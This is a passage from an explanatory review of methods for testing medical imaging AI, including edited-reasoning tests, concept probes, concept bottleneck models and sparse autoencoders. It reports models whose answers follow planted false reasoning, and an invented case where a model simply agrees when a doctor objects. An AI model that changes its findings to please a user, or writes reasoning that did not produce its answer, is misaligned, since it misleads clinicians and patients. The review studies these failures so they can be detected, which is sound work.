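All these tests change the case. Bhowal and Mahanta left the image and question alone and changed the model's reasoning, using yes-or-no questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Their test works like this:

1. The model receives an image and a question, and produces its reasoning and an answer.
2. Another language model changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "left" to "right", and works out which answer the edited text implies.
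3. The researchers return the edited text to the first model, either labelled as evidence or inserted as the beginning of the model's own output, so that it only has to complete the answer.
4. They count how often the answer changes to the one the edited text implies.

| Test | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text supplied as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited text inserted as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
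| Inserted edits that made a finding present or absent | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Inserted edits that swapped left and right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical detail changed at most 3.3% of the answers, so the clinical content did affect them. The models responded least when left and right were swapped, which is worrying because confusing the two can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong kidney or lung. That result is tentative because it comes from only 29 and 38 questions, and no clinician checked whether the edited texts implied a different answer.

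The test shows that a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning, but not where that reasoning came from. Bhowal and Mahanta therefore go too far when they conclude that someone who reads the reasoning of a high-scoring model is reading what produced the answer. A model that inferred fluid from the word "ICU" could write "there is fluid at the left base" and then faithfully answer "yes". A model can also copy its answer from the reasoning, for example by answering "no" when asked whether there is fluid because the reasoning says "there is no fluid". LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged just 11 words, so it often came close to stating the answer.

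A high score can also be a weakness. In these tests, the model still received the image, which often contradicted the edited text. When the researchers supplied the altered reasoning as evidence, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. Its answers followed the false text even more often when a blank grey image replaced the real one, so the real image had provided only a little protection.

### Comparing the description with the image

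A doctor can check the finding a model describes against the film. The best-known study of this kind, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. The study, led by the US National Library of Medicine, tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for physicians who couldn't look anything up and 95.2% for those who could.

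Nine physicians then examined GPT-4V's explanations. Of those that accompanied correct answers, 35.5% had a flaw: 27.2% described the image wrongly or incompletely, and 8.9% contained errors of medical knowledge. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognize that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease. Some of these flaws may have been too minor to matter. But when a description misses the decisive finding and the diagnosis is still right, something outside the description must have helped, perhaps the patient's history or the list of options.

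Newer models still make mistakes about where findings are on an image. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists graded reasoning about 300 chest X-rays without knowing which person or model had written it. Reasoning by human radiologists scored 4.81 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.14 for GPT 5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma 1.5 and 3.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. For getting the location right on X-rays with disease, MedGemma scored 4.62, GPT 5.2 scored 3.42 and Claude scored 2.96.

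These grades measure the quality of the text, not its faithfulness. Even "causal support" grades only whether the conclusion follows from the findings in the text. A trace could get full marks without having influenced the model's answer.

### Systems that return regions, reasons and confidence

Some developers build several kinds of explanation into one product. *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes XMedGPT, which drafts a report, marks the anatomy it mentions and rates the reliability of each statement. To rate a statement, the software turns it into questions about a lesion's presence, location and severity, gives them to the model with the image, and checks whether the answers agree with the draft.

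The marked regions overlapped well with the true anatomy: the shared area averaged 70.3% of the total area covered by the two outlines. But this measures whether the system can find the lower lobe of the right lung, not whether its diagnosis depended on that lobe. The reliability rating had an area under the curve of 0.862 for answers to questions and 0.764 for reports, so it may well help doctors decide what to review first. However, the rating is based on consistency, and a model can use a shortcut consistently. For example, a model that diagnoses fluid whenever it detects a portable machine would give matching answers every time.

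*Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues, 2025) describes xHAIM, which uses one model to predict outcomes for intensive-care patients from notes, measurements and images. By design, a separate language model then writes the explanation, with references to documents in the patient's record. Two people graded 50 explanations for each of two tasks. For pleural effusion, they gave the references average scores of 4.26 and 4.00 out of 5. They also graded factual accuracy and overall quality, but none of the three grades measures whether removing a cited document would change the prediction. One sample explanation of a low risk of death includes the phrase "the model likely weighed", referring to the recent improvement in the patient's lungs. "Likely" is appropriate because the explanation is a guess about how another model reached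 its result.

A more promising design would make the explanation part of the calculation. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) argues that a diagnosis supported only by text is hard to verify, and that the intermediate steps should rest on evidence from the image that people can check. For example, if software diagnosed an enlarged heart by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest, a radiologist could repeat the measurement. The explanation would be faithful because the ratio determined the result. The remaining doubt would be whether the software had found the edges of the heart correctly, which a doctor could check on the film.

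It is easy to ask a model how confident it is. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark for false findings on chest X-rays, ends every question with a request for a confidence from 0 to 100%. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer, so a doctor can't rely on it until someone has compared it with the results of many cases. The audit by Lotfinia and colleagues suggests that confidence is not a sufficient safeguard against answers that ignore the image. Human confidence is an imperfect guide too. In 23.0% of the radiologists' traces that Sharma and colleagues collected, the wording was confident but the findings disagreed with the original report.

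### Questioning a model about an opacity

In an invented case, a 64-year-old man has a chest X-ray, and his note includes "fever and cough for three days, pneumonia suspected" and "hip replacement in 2019". The model reports an opacity at the base of the right lung and labels it probable pneumonia. The doctor wonders whether it is atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, which also looks white on the film.

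The doctor first asks why pneumonia is the model's leading diagnosis. The generated explanation lists a patchy opacity, air-filled airways visible inside it as dark branches, and a fever. The doctor can check the first two on the film and the third in the record. If the dark branches are missing, the explanation contains an error, and the doctor has good reason to look again at the diagnosis. Even if they are present, they may not have led to the diagnosis, because the words "pneumonia suspected" could have produced both the diagnosis and a textbook description that happens to fit.

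Next, the doctor objects that it looks more like atelectasis. The model agrees and now says that the right lung has lost volume. The doctor can check that new claim on the film, but the model's switch is almost no evidence about the lung, because the objection hinted at the new diagnosis. Sticking to pneumonia wouldn't have shown that the model was right either.

How the doctor presents the objection may also matter. Bhowal and Mahanta gave models the same edited finding under different labels. LLaVA-Med changed its answer 38.0% of the time when the finding was labeled "evidence", but only 18.4% when it was labeled as the model's own. MedGemma changed its answer slightly more often for a senior radiologist's note (46.1%) than for a medical student's (42.5%). The doctor could therefore ask for the evidence for and against each diagnosis without revealing a preference.

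Finally, the doctor removes the line about fever, cough and suspected pneumonia. It isn't enough to tell the model to ignore the line, because the words would still be in the conversation. The doctor has to start a new session with the same film and the shortened note. Since answers can vary from run to run, the doctor tries each version ten times:

| Note | Runs that report pneumonia |
|---|---|
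| Complete | 9 of 10 |
| Without the line about fever, cough and suspected pneumonia | 3 of 10 |
| Without the line about the hip replacement | 9 of 10 |

Deleting the line about the fever evidently made a difference, and the last row suggests that deleting just any line would not. This result is direct evidence of what the diagnosis depended on, unlike the two replies. But the line contained both symptoms and another doctor's suspicion, so the doctor would have to delete each separately to find out which mattered. If the number had stayed at nine, it could have meant that the film alone was enough, or that the model reports pneumonia for almost any similar film.

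A doctor can also compare the explanations from these runs. If the runs that report atelectasis describe the same patchy opacity with dark branches as the runs that report the other diagnosis, that description didn't determine which diagnosis the model gave.

### What questioning is good for

A doctor doesn't need a faithful explanation to find a factual error. GPT-4V once described three CT images when the quiz contained only two, a mistake anyone looking at the page could see. The most useful questions are therefore about details the doctor can look up, such as which lobe, which earlier film or which blood test. Doctors should also check the side, left or right, separately in the reasoning and the final answer, because the models Bhowal and Mahanta tested often failed to carry a change of side from one to the other.

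Questioning a model can also bring up a diagnosis the doctor hadn't considered. GPT-4V correctly answered 36 of the 46 quiz questions that physicians got wrong when working without references. If a model suggests a rare disease, the doctor can order a test for it, and the result doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the suggestion.

This works less well for predictions that a doctor can't check independently. When xHAIM predicts that a patient has a low risk of dying within 48 hours, the doctor can open every document in the explanation and confirm that the lungs have improved and the brain scan shows no bleeding. But the doctor can't calculate the risk from those facts. The prediction depends on how the model weighed them, and the explanation is only a guess at that.

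## Can the model be tested for known clinical concepts?

A model can answer a doctor's questions in medical terms, but those terms may have little to do with its embeddings, the numbers it uses internally to represent its input. Researchers can also test the model for a specific concept, meaning a property that clinicians already name, such as pleural effusion or an irregular border. They collect examples with and without the concept, then test whether the embeddings encode it and whether it affects the model's output. They can also build a model that has to name the concepts before it gives a diagnosis.

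### Is the concept in the embedding?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on embeddings to test whether they carry a given concept. The tester runs films with and without an effusion through the model, stores the embedding *h* of each film, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

is close to 1 for films with an effusion and close to 0 for the others. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe also works on new films, the embeddings carry information that tracks the concept.

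The two invented patients both had 1.4 on coordinate 17. On coordinate 203, the outpatient with an effusion had 0.5 and the intensive-care patient without one had −1.4. A probe with a weight of 2 on each coordinate and *b* = −1.9 gives the outpatient a probability of 87% and the intensive-care patient 13%, so it correctly identifies the patient with the effusion. But the model doesn't have to use the weights the probe learned, and later layers that use only coordinate 17 still can't distinguish the two patients.

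Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, found such a gap in real models. They asked five open models whether chest films showed a pneumothorax. On 432 films in which radiologists had outlined one, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none, even in the 144 films with the largest pneumothoraces. Yet linear probes on the last layer of these two models separated these films from an equal number without a pneumothorax, with areas under the curve of 0.746 and 0.716. For MedGemma and Lingshu, which detected 47% and 86% of the cases, the probes reached 0.891 and 0.851.

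Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failing models represent the finding but suppress it at the output. Their probe can't establish this because, as they concede, it shows only that the finding can be decoded, not that the model uses it. The probe may also have detected chest drains, which many patients with a pneumothorax in the NIH films already had. When the researchers kept only the positive NIH films without a visible drain, the area under the curve fell from 0.786 to 0.598 for Lingshu and to below the chance level of 0.5 for the two failing models. That subset had only 92 films, and a model had labeled the drains, so Kale and Bajwa rely instead on films in which radiologists outlined the pneumothorax. The outlines confirm that the air is present, but those films can also show drains, which may have helped the probe there too.

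Comparing layers can show where information gets lost. In Qwen2.5-VL, the pneumothorax was easiest to decode in the first layer and became harder to decode towards the output, while in Lingshu it was easiest to decode around layer 27, near the output. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) uses the same approach to study shortcuts, placing 17 probes along the image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical image-text model.

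Probes often answer much more accurately than the models themselves. In *MedProb* (2026), Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios trained probes to pick the right option in multiple-choice questions about medical images. The general-purpose model Gemma-4B answered 57.0% of pathology questions correctly, and a probe on its embeddings answered 86.4% correctly. But the probe was trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples, while the model was given none. The embeddings also included information from the question and the answer options, so part of the gain may come from patterns in the text, like those that let Asadi and colleagues' small text model beat radiologists without any X-rays.

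### Does the output respond to the concept?

A concept activation vector goes a step further than a probe. It is a direction in the space of embeddings that points from films without the concept towards films with it. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. As *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains, testers usually train a linear classifier and take the direction at right angles to its boundary. A simpler way is to subtract the average embedding of the counterexamples from the average embedding of the examples. The tester then asks how fast the model's score would rise if the embedding moved slightly in that direction:

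sensitivity = gradient of the score · concept direction

In the invented embedding, an effusion adds 1.4 to coordinate 17 and 0.5 to coordinate 203. Scaled to length 1, the effusion direction is (0.94, 0.34). If the model's score is the sum of the two coordinates, its gradient is (1, 1) and its sensitivity to effusion is 0.94 + 0.34 = 1.28. If the score is coordinate 17 alone, the gradient is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 0.94.

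| Examples used to find the direction | Direction (rounded) | Sensitivity of the model that adds both coordinates | Sensitivity of the model that uses only coordinate 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, other facts balanced | (0.94, 0.34) | 1.28 | 0.94 |
| Portable machine, other facts balanced | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Effusion, with all examples from intensive care | (0.95, −0.31) | 0.65 | 0.95 |

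Both models respond to effusion, so a tester who checked only that concept would pass them both. Testing for the portable machine reveals the faulty one. In the last row, every example of effusion is a portable film with "ICU" in the note, and none of the counterexamples are. The resulting direction mixes effusion, the portable machine and the ICU note, so the faulty model looks more sensitive to "effusion" than the sound one.

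In a real network the gradient differs from film to film, so testers compute the sensitivity for many films of one diagnosis and report the share with a positive value. This procedure is called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). If 80 of 100 pneumonia films have a positive sensitivity to consolidation, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't measure how strong the effect is, so a concept that barely affects the model's output can still score 1.

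*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that the method assumes a straight boundary between films with and without the concept, and depends heavily on the quality, number and variety of the examples. The method can also be manipulated, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes one such attack. In an early use of the method in dermatology, *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) reported a strong correlation between the concepts a skin-lesion classifier had learned and those dermatologists use. In pathology, the method is still used mostly in research. Probes and concept directions both require access to the model's internal numbers, so a hospital can't run them on a closed model.

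### Models that have to name their findings

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores the image for a list of named concepts, and a second, usually simple, part computes the diagnosis from those scores. A doctor can overrule a score, and the second part then recalculates the diagnosis.

Suppose that an invented model for breast ultrasound uses three findings from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging. Its score is

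score = −2.0 + 2.5 × spiculated margin + 1.5 × irregular shape + 1.2 × non-parallel orientation

A spiculated margin has spikes radiating from the edge of the lump. The model gives the margin 0.1, the shape 0.8 and the orientation 0.2, so the score is −0.31. The formula used for the linear probe turns that into a 42% probability of cancer. The radiologist looks at the scan, sees spikes and sets the margin to 1. In models of this type the score changes by

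(corrected value − predicted value) × weight

as Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) set out in *When Lower Harm Misleads*. Here that is (1 − 0.1) × 2.5 = 2.25, and the probability rises to 87%.

Now suppose that the lump is in fact a cancer with a round shape, so the model was wrong about the shape too.

| Findings the radiologist corrects | Score | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31 | 42% |
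| Margin only | 1.94 | 87% |
| Shape only | −1.51 | 18% |
| Margin and shape | 0.74 | 68% |

A radiologist who corrected only the shape would push the diagnosis the wrong way, because the two errors had partly cancelled each other out. *TRACE* (2026) reports this problem in a real bottleneck model, which judges whether a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. When the researchers corrected more than two randomly chosen concepts, the model performed worse than it had with no corrections. The concepts depended on each other, so a corrected tumour measurement could contradict an uncorrected percentage change.

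Developers can train a model to make such harm rarer, but this can also make corrections less useful. Lai and colleagues compared two training methods on three collections of breast ultrasound images. One minimized the average error over the possible corrections, and the other the worst error. Starting from the same uncorrected predictions, the worst-case method reduced the harm from corrections in all 21 comparisons but reduced their benefit by even more. Corrections can't harm the predictions of a model that ignores them, so a claim that corrections are safe means little without a measure of how much they help.

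*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) found that the benefit of replacing every wrong concept varied widely. The area under the curve rose by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. These corrections were ideal because the researchers knew which concepts were wrong, whereas a doctor would not.

People also have to make the corrections. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 lay participants on two non-medical tasks. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. When telling two sparrow species apart, participants were right 88% of the time if they changed at least one concept and 79% if they changed none, though those who made changes may have been more engaged. When spotting fraudulent emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" were more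 subjective, changing concepts made no significant difference. Many radiological findings are probably more subjective than the sparrow concepts but less subjective than the email ones.

### What bottlenecks miss and what leaks through

A strict bottleneck can base its diagnosis only on listed concepts. If the list for skin lesions omits a sign, the model can't use it and becomes less accurate. Some developers therefore add a bypass, which carries unnamed information from the image straight to the diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that removing the bypass from such models can make them much less accurate. But with a bypass, the diagnosis can still depend partly on unnamed information even after a doctor has corrected every finding on the list.

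Concept scores can also carry extra information to the second stage without a bypass, even when the scores are accurate. Researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose a model gives effusions a score of 0.91 on standing films and 0.97 on portable ones. A doctor reads both as "effusion present", but the second stage can learn that 0.97 also indicates a portable machine. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model predict "male".

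*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy:

leakage = accuracy with the model's concept scores − best possible accuracy with the true concepts

A negative result counts as zero. If the true findings allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the extra six points came from something other than the named findings. A result of zero doesn't prove that nothing leaked, since errors elsewhere can cancel out the gain. Leakage can also make a correct change to a finding worsen the diagnosis, because when the doctor changes 0.97 to exactly 1, the hidden information disappears. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a more general measure, but they have validated it mainly on synthetic data.

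One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second stage, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding removes the code in the decimals, but also the difference between a definite effusion and a doubtful one. Another remedy is to train the two stages separately and teach the second only from true concept labels, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the predicted scores. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), researchers first found leakage in models whose stages they had trained together, and later in models whose second stage learned from the first stage's predictions.

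The concept labels are another weak point. For *SkinCon* (2023), dermatologists labelled 3,230 skin images with 48 concepts, but only 22 appear in at least 50 images. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* reduced the labelling work by training its models with concept labels for just 10% of the images.

Experts' labels can also be biased. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared SkinCon's labels across skin tones within the same disease. Annotators had marked erythema (redness) far less often on dark skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if they marked it on half of the images of light skin, they would mark it on about 15% of the images of dark skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so some of the gap may reflect what the photographs show. A model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images. If a dermatologist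 overlooked redness on a dark-skinned patient, the model might therefore overlook it too.

### Automatic concept labels

Kim, Gadgil and colleagues built MONET to avoid labelling every image by hand (*Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model*, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). They trained it by the contrastive method on 105,550 skin images and their descriptions from medical articles and textbooks. MONET labels an image by scoring how similar it is to a term such as "erythema", so adding a concept takes only a new phrase. According to the model's description, reproduced in AlphaNeural's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, dermatologists verified that the labels were accurate, and MONET was competitive with models trained on hand-labelled concepts.

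Automatic labels let a tester audit a whole dataset. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* describes how the MONET team labelled more than 70,000 close-up images of skin lesions from ISIC, the largest public collection. The link between concepts and cancer differed between image sources, so a model trained on one source may fail on another. A tester can also use the labels to audit a finished model, by comparing the concepts in the images it got right with those in the images it got wrong.

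MONET's labels come from a model that is itself opaque. If descriptions of one disease often mention redness, MONET may give a high redness score to any image that looks like that disease. Dermatologists therefore need to check a sample of the labels for each concept and skin tone before relying on an audit.

*A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) later used MONET to predict concepts for diagnosing skin lesions. *Derm1M* (2025) provides about a million image-text pairs covering 130 clinical concepts. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) still describes manual concept labels as sparse and poorly standardized.

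ConceptCLIP extends the approach beyond skin. In a summary of SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026), its developers say they trained it on 23 million images with captions and standardized medical concepts. A bottleneck model built on it beat the next-best bottleneck by 6.13 points of area under the curve. In some settings, but apparently not all, it matched or exceeded models without a bottleneck, so naming the findings does not always reduce accuracy.

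Eight clinicians assessed 92 cases before and after seeing ConceptCLIP's concept explanations. Their accuracy in identifying findings rose from 68.1% to 76.2%, but a second look at each case may have helped even without the explanations.

### RadPRISM

RadPRISM keeps clinical concepts apart from the start of training. In ordinary contrastive training, the heart, the tubes and the ribs all share one embedding. Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *RadPRISM*, instead give each film 19 embeddings, one for each concept on a list drawn up by two radiologists. The system works as follows:

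1. A language model running inside the hospital splits each report into passages about the 19 concepts, which include effusion, fracture and pacemaker.
2. A layer on top of the image encoder gathers a separate embedding for each concept from the film's patches.
3. Contrastive training then compares the film's effusion embedding only with effusion passages. It does the same for the other 18 concepts and averages the losses. Films whose reports have no passage on a concept don't count towards that concept's loss.

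The team trained RadPRISM on an archive of 323,562 chest X-rays from a university hospital in Munich. Its average area under the curve was 0.868, compared with 0.717 for a model that used the same encoders and reports but matched whole X-rays with whole reports. On X-rays from Stanford, it reached 0.861 for the concepts on both hospitals' lists.

In the reader study, six radiology residents, supervised by two board-certified radiologists, judged RadPRISM's output for 200 films, half from Munich and half from Stanford. RadPRISM classified each finding as present or absent, marked a region, and retrieved the three most similar descriptions of that concept from old reports.

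| Output | Judged correct, average over 19 concepts | Lowest result for a single concept |
|---|---|---|
| Finding present or absent | 83% | 55% (fracture) |
| Region marked by the attention map | 85% | 61% (pneumothorax) |
| Description among the top three | 78% | 64% (other bone findings and other devices) |

The retrieved descriptions can include details that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as the side, the extent or the type of device. The readers more often judged the outputs correct when the description agreed with the yes-or-no result, so a doctor could treat a disagreement as a warning about that finding. The averages are harder to interpret because a system that always answered "absent" would also do well on rare findings.

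The readers judged whether the output was correct, but not what it depended on. On the Stanford films, RadPRISM detected pneumothorax with an area under the curve of 0.973, but the hottest point of its map fell inside the radiologists' outline only 10% of the time (uncertainty range 0 to 30%, from a small sample). Drexel and colleagues think the thin edge of the lung was too fine for the image resolution, and that the model probably relied on clues such as chest tubes. An embedding reserved for pneumothorax can evidently come to represent chest tubes if the two often appear together in the training data.

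### What a passed or failed test means

When a model passes a probe for a finding, a clinician can conclude that its embeddings carry information associated with that finding. This is no reason to trust the model's answers about the finding, since Qwen2.5-VL passed but detected no cases of pneumothorax. For each finding, the clinician still needs to know how many cases the model detects and how many false alarms it raises.

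A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing from the model. Poor labels, too few examples or a curved boundary between the groups can make a probe fail. The probe for Qwen2.5-VL scored only 0.545 on the NIH films, whose labels came from reports, but 0.716 on the films with radiologists' outlines.

Concept directions are most informative when testers use them to check concepts that should not affect the model's output. If moving along the direction for a portable machine raises the effusion score, the clinician has a specific reason to ask for separate error rates on portable and standing films. If the score doesn't rise, that is reassuring about portable machines, but the model could still be relying on chest drains or hospital stamps.

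With a bottleneck model, a doctor can run the test on their own patient. If correcting the margin finding moves the probability of cancer from 42% to 87%, the model is using the margin, and the doctor can judge whether it relies on it too heavily. If a correction that should matter changes almost nothing, the model may give the finding little weight or get the same information by a route that bypasses the listed findings. In that case, the doctor should not treat the list as the reason for the diagnosis.

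These tests can detect only cues that someone has thought to name, so other researchers search the embeddings without a preset list of features.

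## Can sparse autoencoders reveal what the model has learned?

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an embedding using a few features from a large learned set. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so in principle they could reveal a hospital stamp or an inverted colour scheme that no tester had thought of. But the features come without names, so someone has to work out what each one stands for and whether the model uses it.

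### From an embedding to a few features

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, takes an embedding *h* and calculates how active each feature is:

f = max(0, E(h − b) + c)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the embedding from those activations alone:

ĥ = D f + b

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Training sets all four. Each column of *D* is the direction in which one feature moves the embedding. Negative activations become zero, so most features are off for any given patient.

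Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained an autoencoder on the chest X-ray embeddings of MedCLIP with the standard loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the most active features, up to a fixed average number per embedding. Some limit on activity is essential because an autoencoder usually has far more features than the embedding has coordinates, and without a limit it could copy the embedding without separating anything. MedSAE turns 512 coordinates into 8,192 features, of which about 16 are active for a typical film.

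The invented embedding from earlier is small enough to do by hand. An effusion adds 1.4 to coordinate 17 and 0.5 to coordinate 203. A portable machine and the word "ICU" together add 1.4 and −1.4. Suppose that training has found these two directions. The encoder then computes:

feature A = (coordinate 17 + coordinate 203) / 1.9

feature B = (0.5 × coordinate 17 − 1.4 × coordinate 203) / 2.66

| Patient | Coordinate 17 | Coordinate 203 | Feature A | Feature B |
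|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient with an effusion | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Intensive care, no effusion | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Intensive care, with an effusion | 2.8 | −0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Portable film, no effusion, no "ICU" in the note | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.57 |

The first two patients had the same value on coordinate 17, but each now has a different active feature. A doctor who knew that A meant effusion and B meant bedside care could read the table directly.

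In the last row, the machine and the note move the embedding in the same direction, so they share feature B, and no autoencoder could separate them. The limit on active features can also hide a finding. If only one feature could be active, the best choice for the third patient would be B, with a reconstruction error of 2.21 compared with 3.92 for A, and the effusion would disappear. Real autoencoders allow dozens of active features or more, but a small nodule may still be lost this way if it barely changes the embedding.

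### Naming the features

To name a feature, researchers collect the images that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Because there are thousands of features, they usually have another AI model do this. The name is a guess that needs to be tested.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the embeddings of two image models, the biomedical model BiomedParse and the general-purpose model DINOv3, using 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. For each image model, they selected the 100 features whose top images had the most consistent anatomy. They gave a third model, MedGemma, five of a feature's top images, along with details such as the type of scan and the body part, and had it write a description. In a separate call, they gave MedGemma the same images with five descriptions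 and had it pick the right one. It picked correctly for 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features, compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

This is a fairly easy test. The researchers had already selected the most consistent features. The four wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random, so MedGemma may often have needed only to tell an abdomen from a knee. MedGemma also wrote and judged each description using the same images, so a correct choice doesn't show that the description would predict which other images activate the feature.

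A detection test checks whether a feature's name matches what activates it, at least when the test uses new examples. The testers give a model the name and a mixture of examples, half of which activate the feature, and ask which ones fit. For MedSAE, MedGemma both wrote the names and took the test. It scored above 70%, where chance is 50%, for 21 differently named features, compared with two for the raw coordinates of MedCLIP's embedding. Accuracy dropped when the researchers shuffled the names among the features, so the names carried information. The autoencoder had 16 times as many candidates as the embedding, so comparing 21 with two overstates its advantage, though Renzulli and colleagues also report that a larger share of its features were well named. About 30% of MedSAE's features never became active.

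Some of the feature names are clinically worrying. One feature is "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place", and another combines a cardiac device with fluid in the lungs. When a feature covers both a pneumothorax and tubes, doctors can't tell from it whether the model detects the pneumothorax or only the tubes, as with the chest drains. The mixture may be in the embedding or the autoencoder, or it may be only in the name, because the top images probably showed both.

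Features are even harder to name in a model that writes reports. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, the Microsoft model from the Hyderabad heat map audit. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the numbers in the middle layer of MAIRA-2's language model. GPT-4o then named each feature from 50 examples, and the team scored the name on 200 others. The score, called F1, penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect name gets 1, and random guessing gets about 0.5.

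Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The highest-scoring names included chest tube placement or removal (0.96), the use of the word "however" to hint at a problem (0.93), and a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89). Several features had nearly the same name. Many of the low-scoring features had vague descriptions, such as "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings."

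These figures may make MAIRA-2 look less interpretable than it is. The team gave GPT-4o only the text that accompanied each film, because earlier work had cast doubt on how well GPT-4 models read X-rays. A feature that responds to something visible but unreported would be almost impossible to name from text alone. Using only text also makes the names that scored well less reliable, because MAIRA-2 can receive the patient's previous report as well as the new film. A feature named "Presence of atelectasis in imaging findings" might respond to a collapsed lung on the film or to the word "atelectasis" in the previous report.

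Doctors have occasionally taken the detection test themselves. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applied the method to a system that retrieves medical texts, five medical experts predicted from a feature's description whether a passage would activate it. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result shows that good descriptions make sense to clinicians, but not how common they are.

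### Good reconstruction with little meaning

A low reconstruction error does not prove that an autoencoder has found the right features. Wesp and colleagues tested this with a version of BiomedParse whose weights were random. Such a network has learned nothing about anatomy, but it still turns every image into an embedding, and an autoencoder can still learn to reconstruct the embeddings.

Wesp and colleagues measured reconstruction quality with R², the share of the variation between embeddings that the reconstruction reproduces. They tried 32 autoencoder settings for each model, then tested how well the features could identify anatomy.

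| Model | R² of the reconstruction | Area under the curve for anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890 to 0.941 | about 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3 | 0.649 to 0.841 | about 0.85 at best |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.587 to 0.915 | 0.606 to 0.651 |

In some settings, the autoencoder reconstructed the random network's embeddings more accurately than it reconstructed DINOv3's in any setting. Yet DINOv3's features were far better at identifying anatomy. A vendor's report that its autoencoder reproduces 90% of the variation is therefore almost no evidence that the features would mean anything to a doctor.

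The full embeddings reached areas under the curve of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. Ten features kept 87.8% of the BiomedParse figure and 82.4% of the DINOv3 figure, or about 0.80 and 0.75. Like the benchmark scores without images, these percentages include what guessing would achieve, which here is 0.5. Counting only the part above chance, the ten features kept only about 73% and 61%, which is still a lot for ten numbers out of more than a thousand.

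A small set of an autoencoder's features can predict better than the full embedding they came from. *GeoSAE* (2026) analysed a foundation model for brain MRI. On one prediction task, 16 chosen features scored 0.746, compared with 0.687 for the model's raw embedding of 768 numbers and 0.574 for 16 features picked at random. Five of the chosen features related to Alzheimer's disease, six to the patient's sex and five to genetics.

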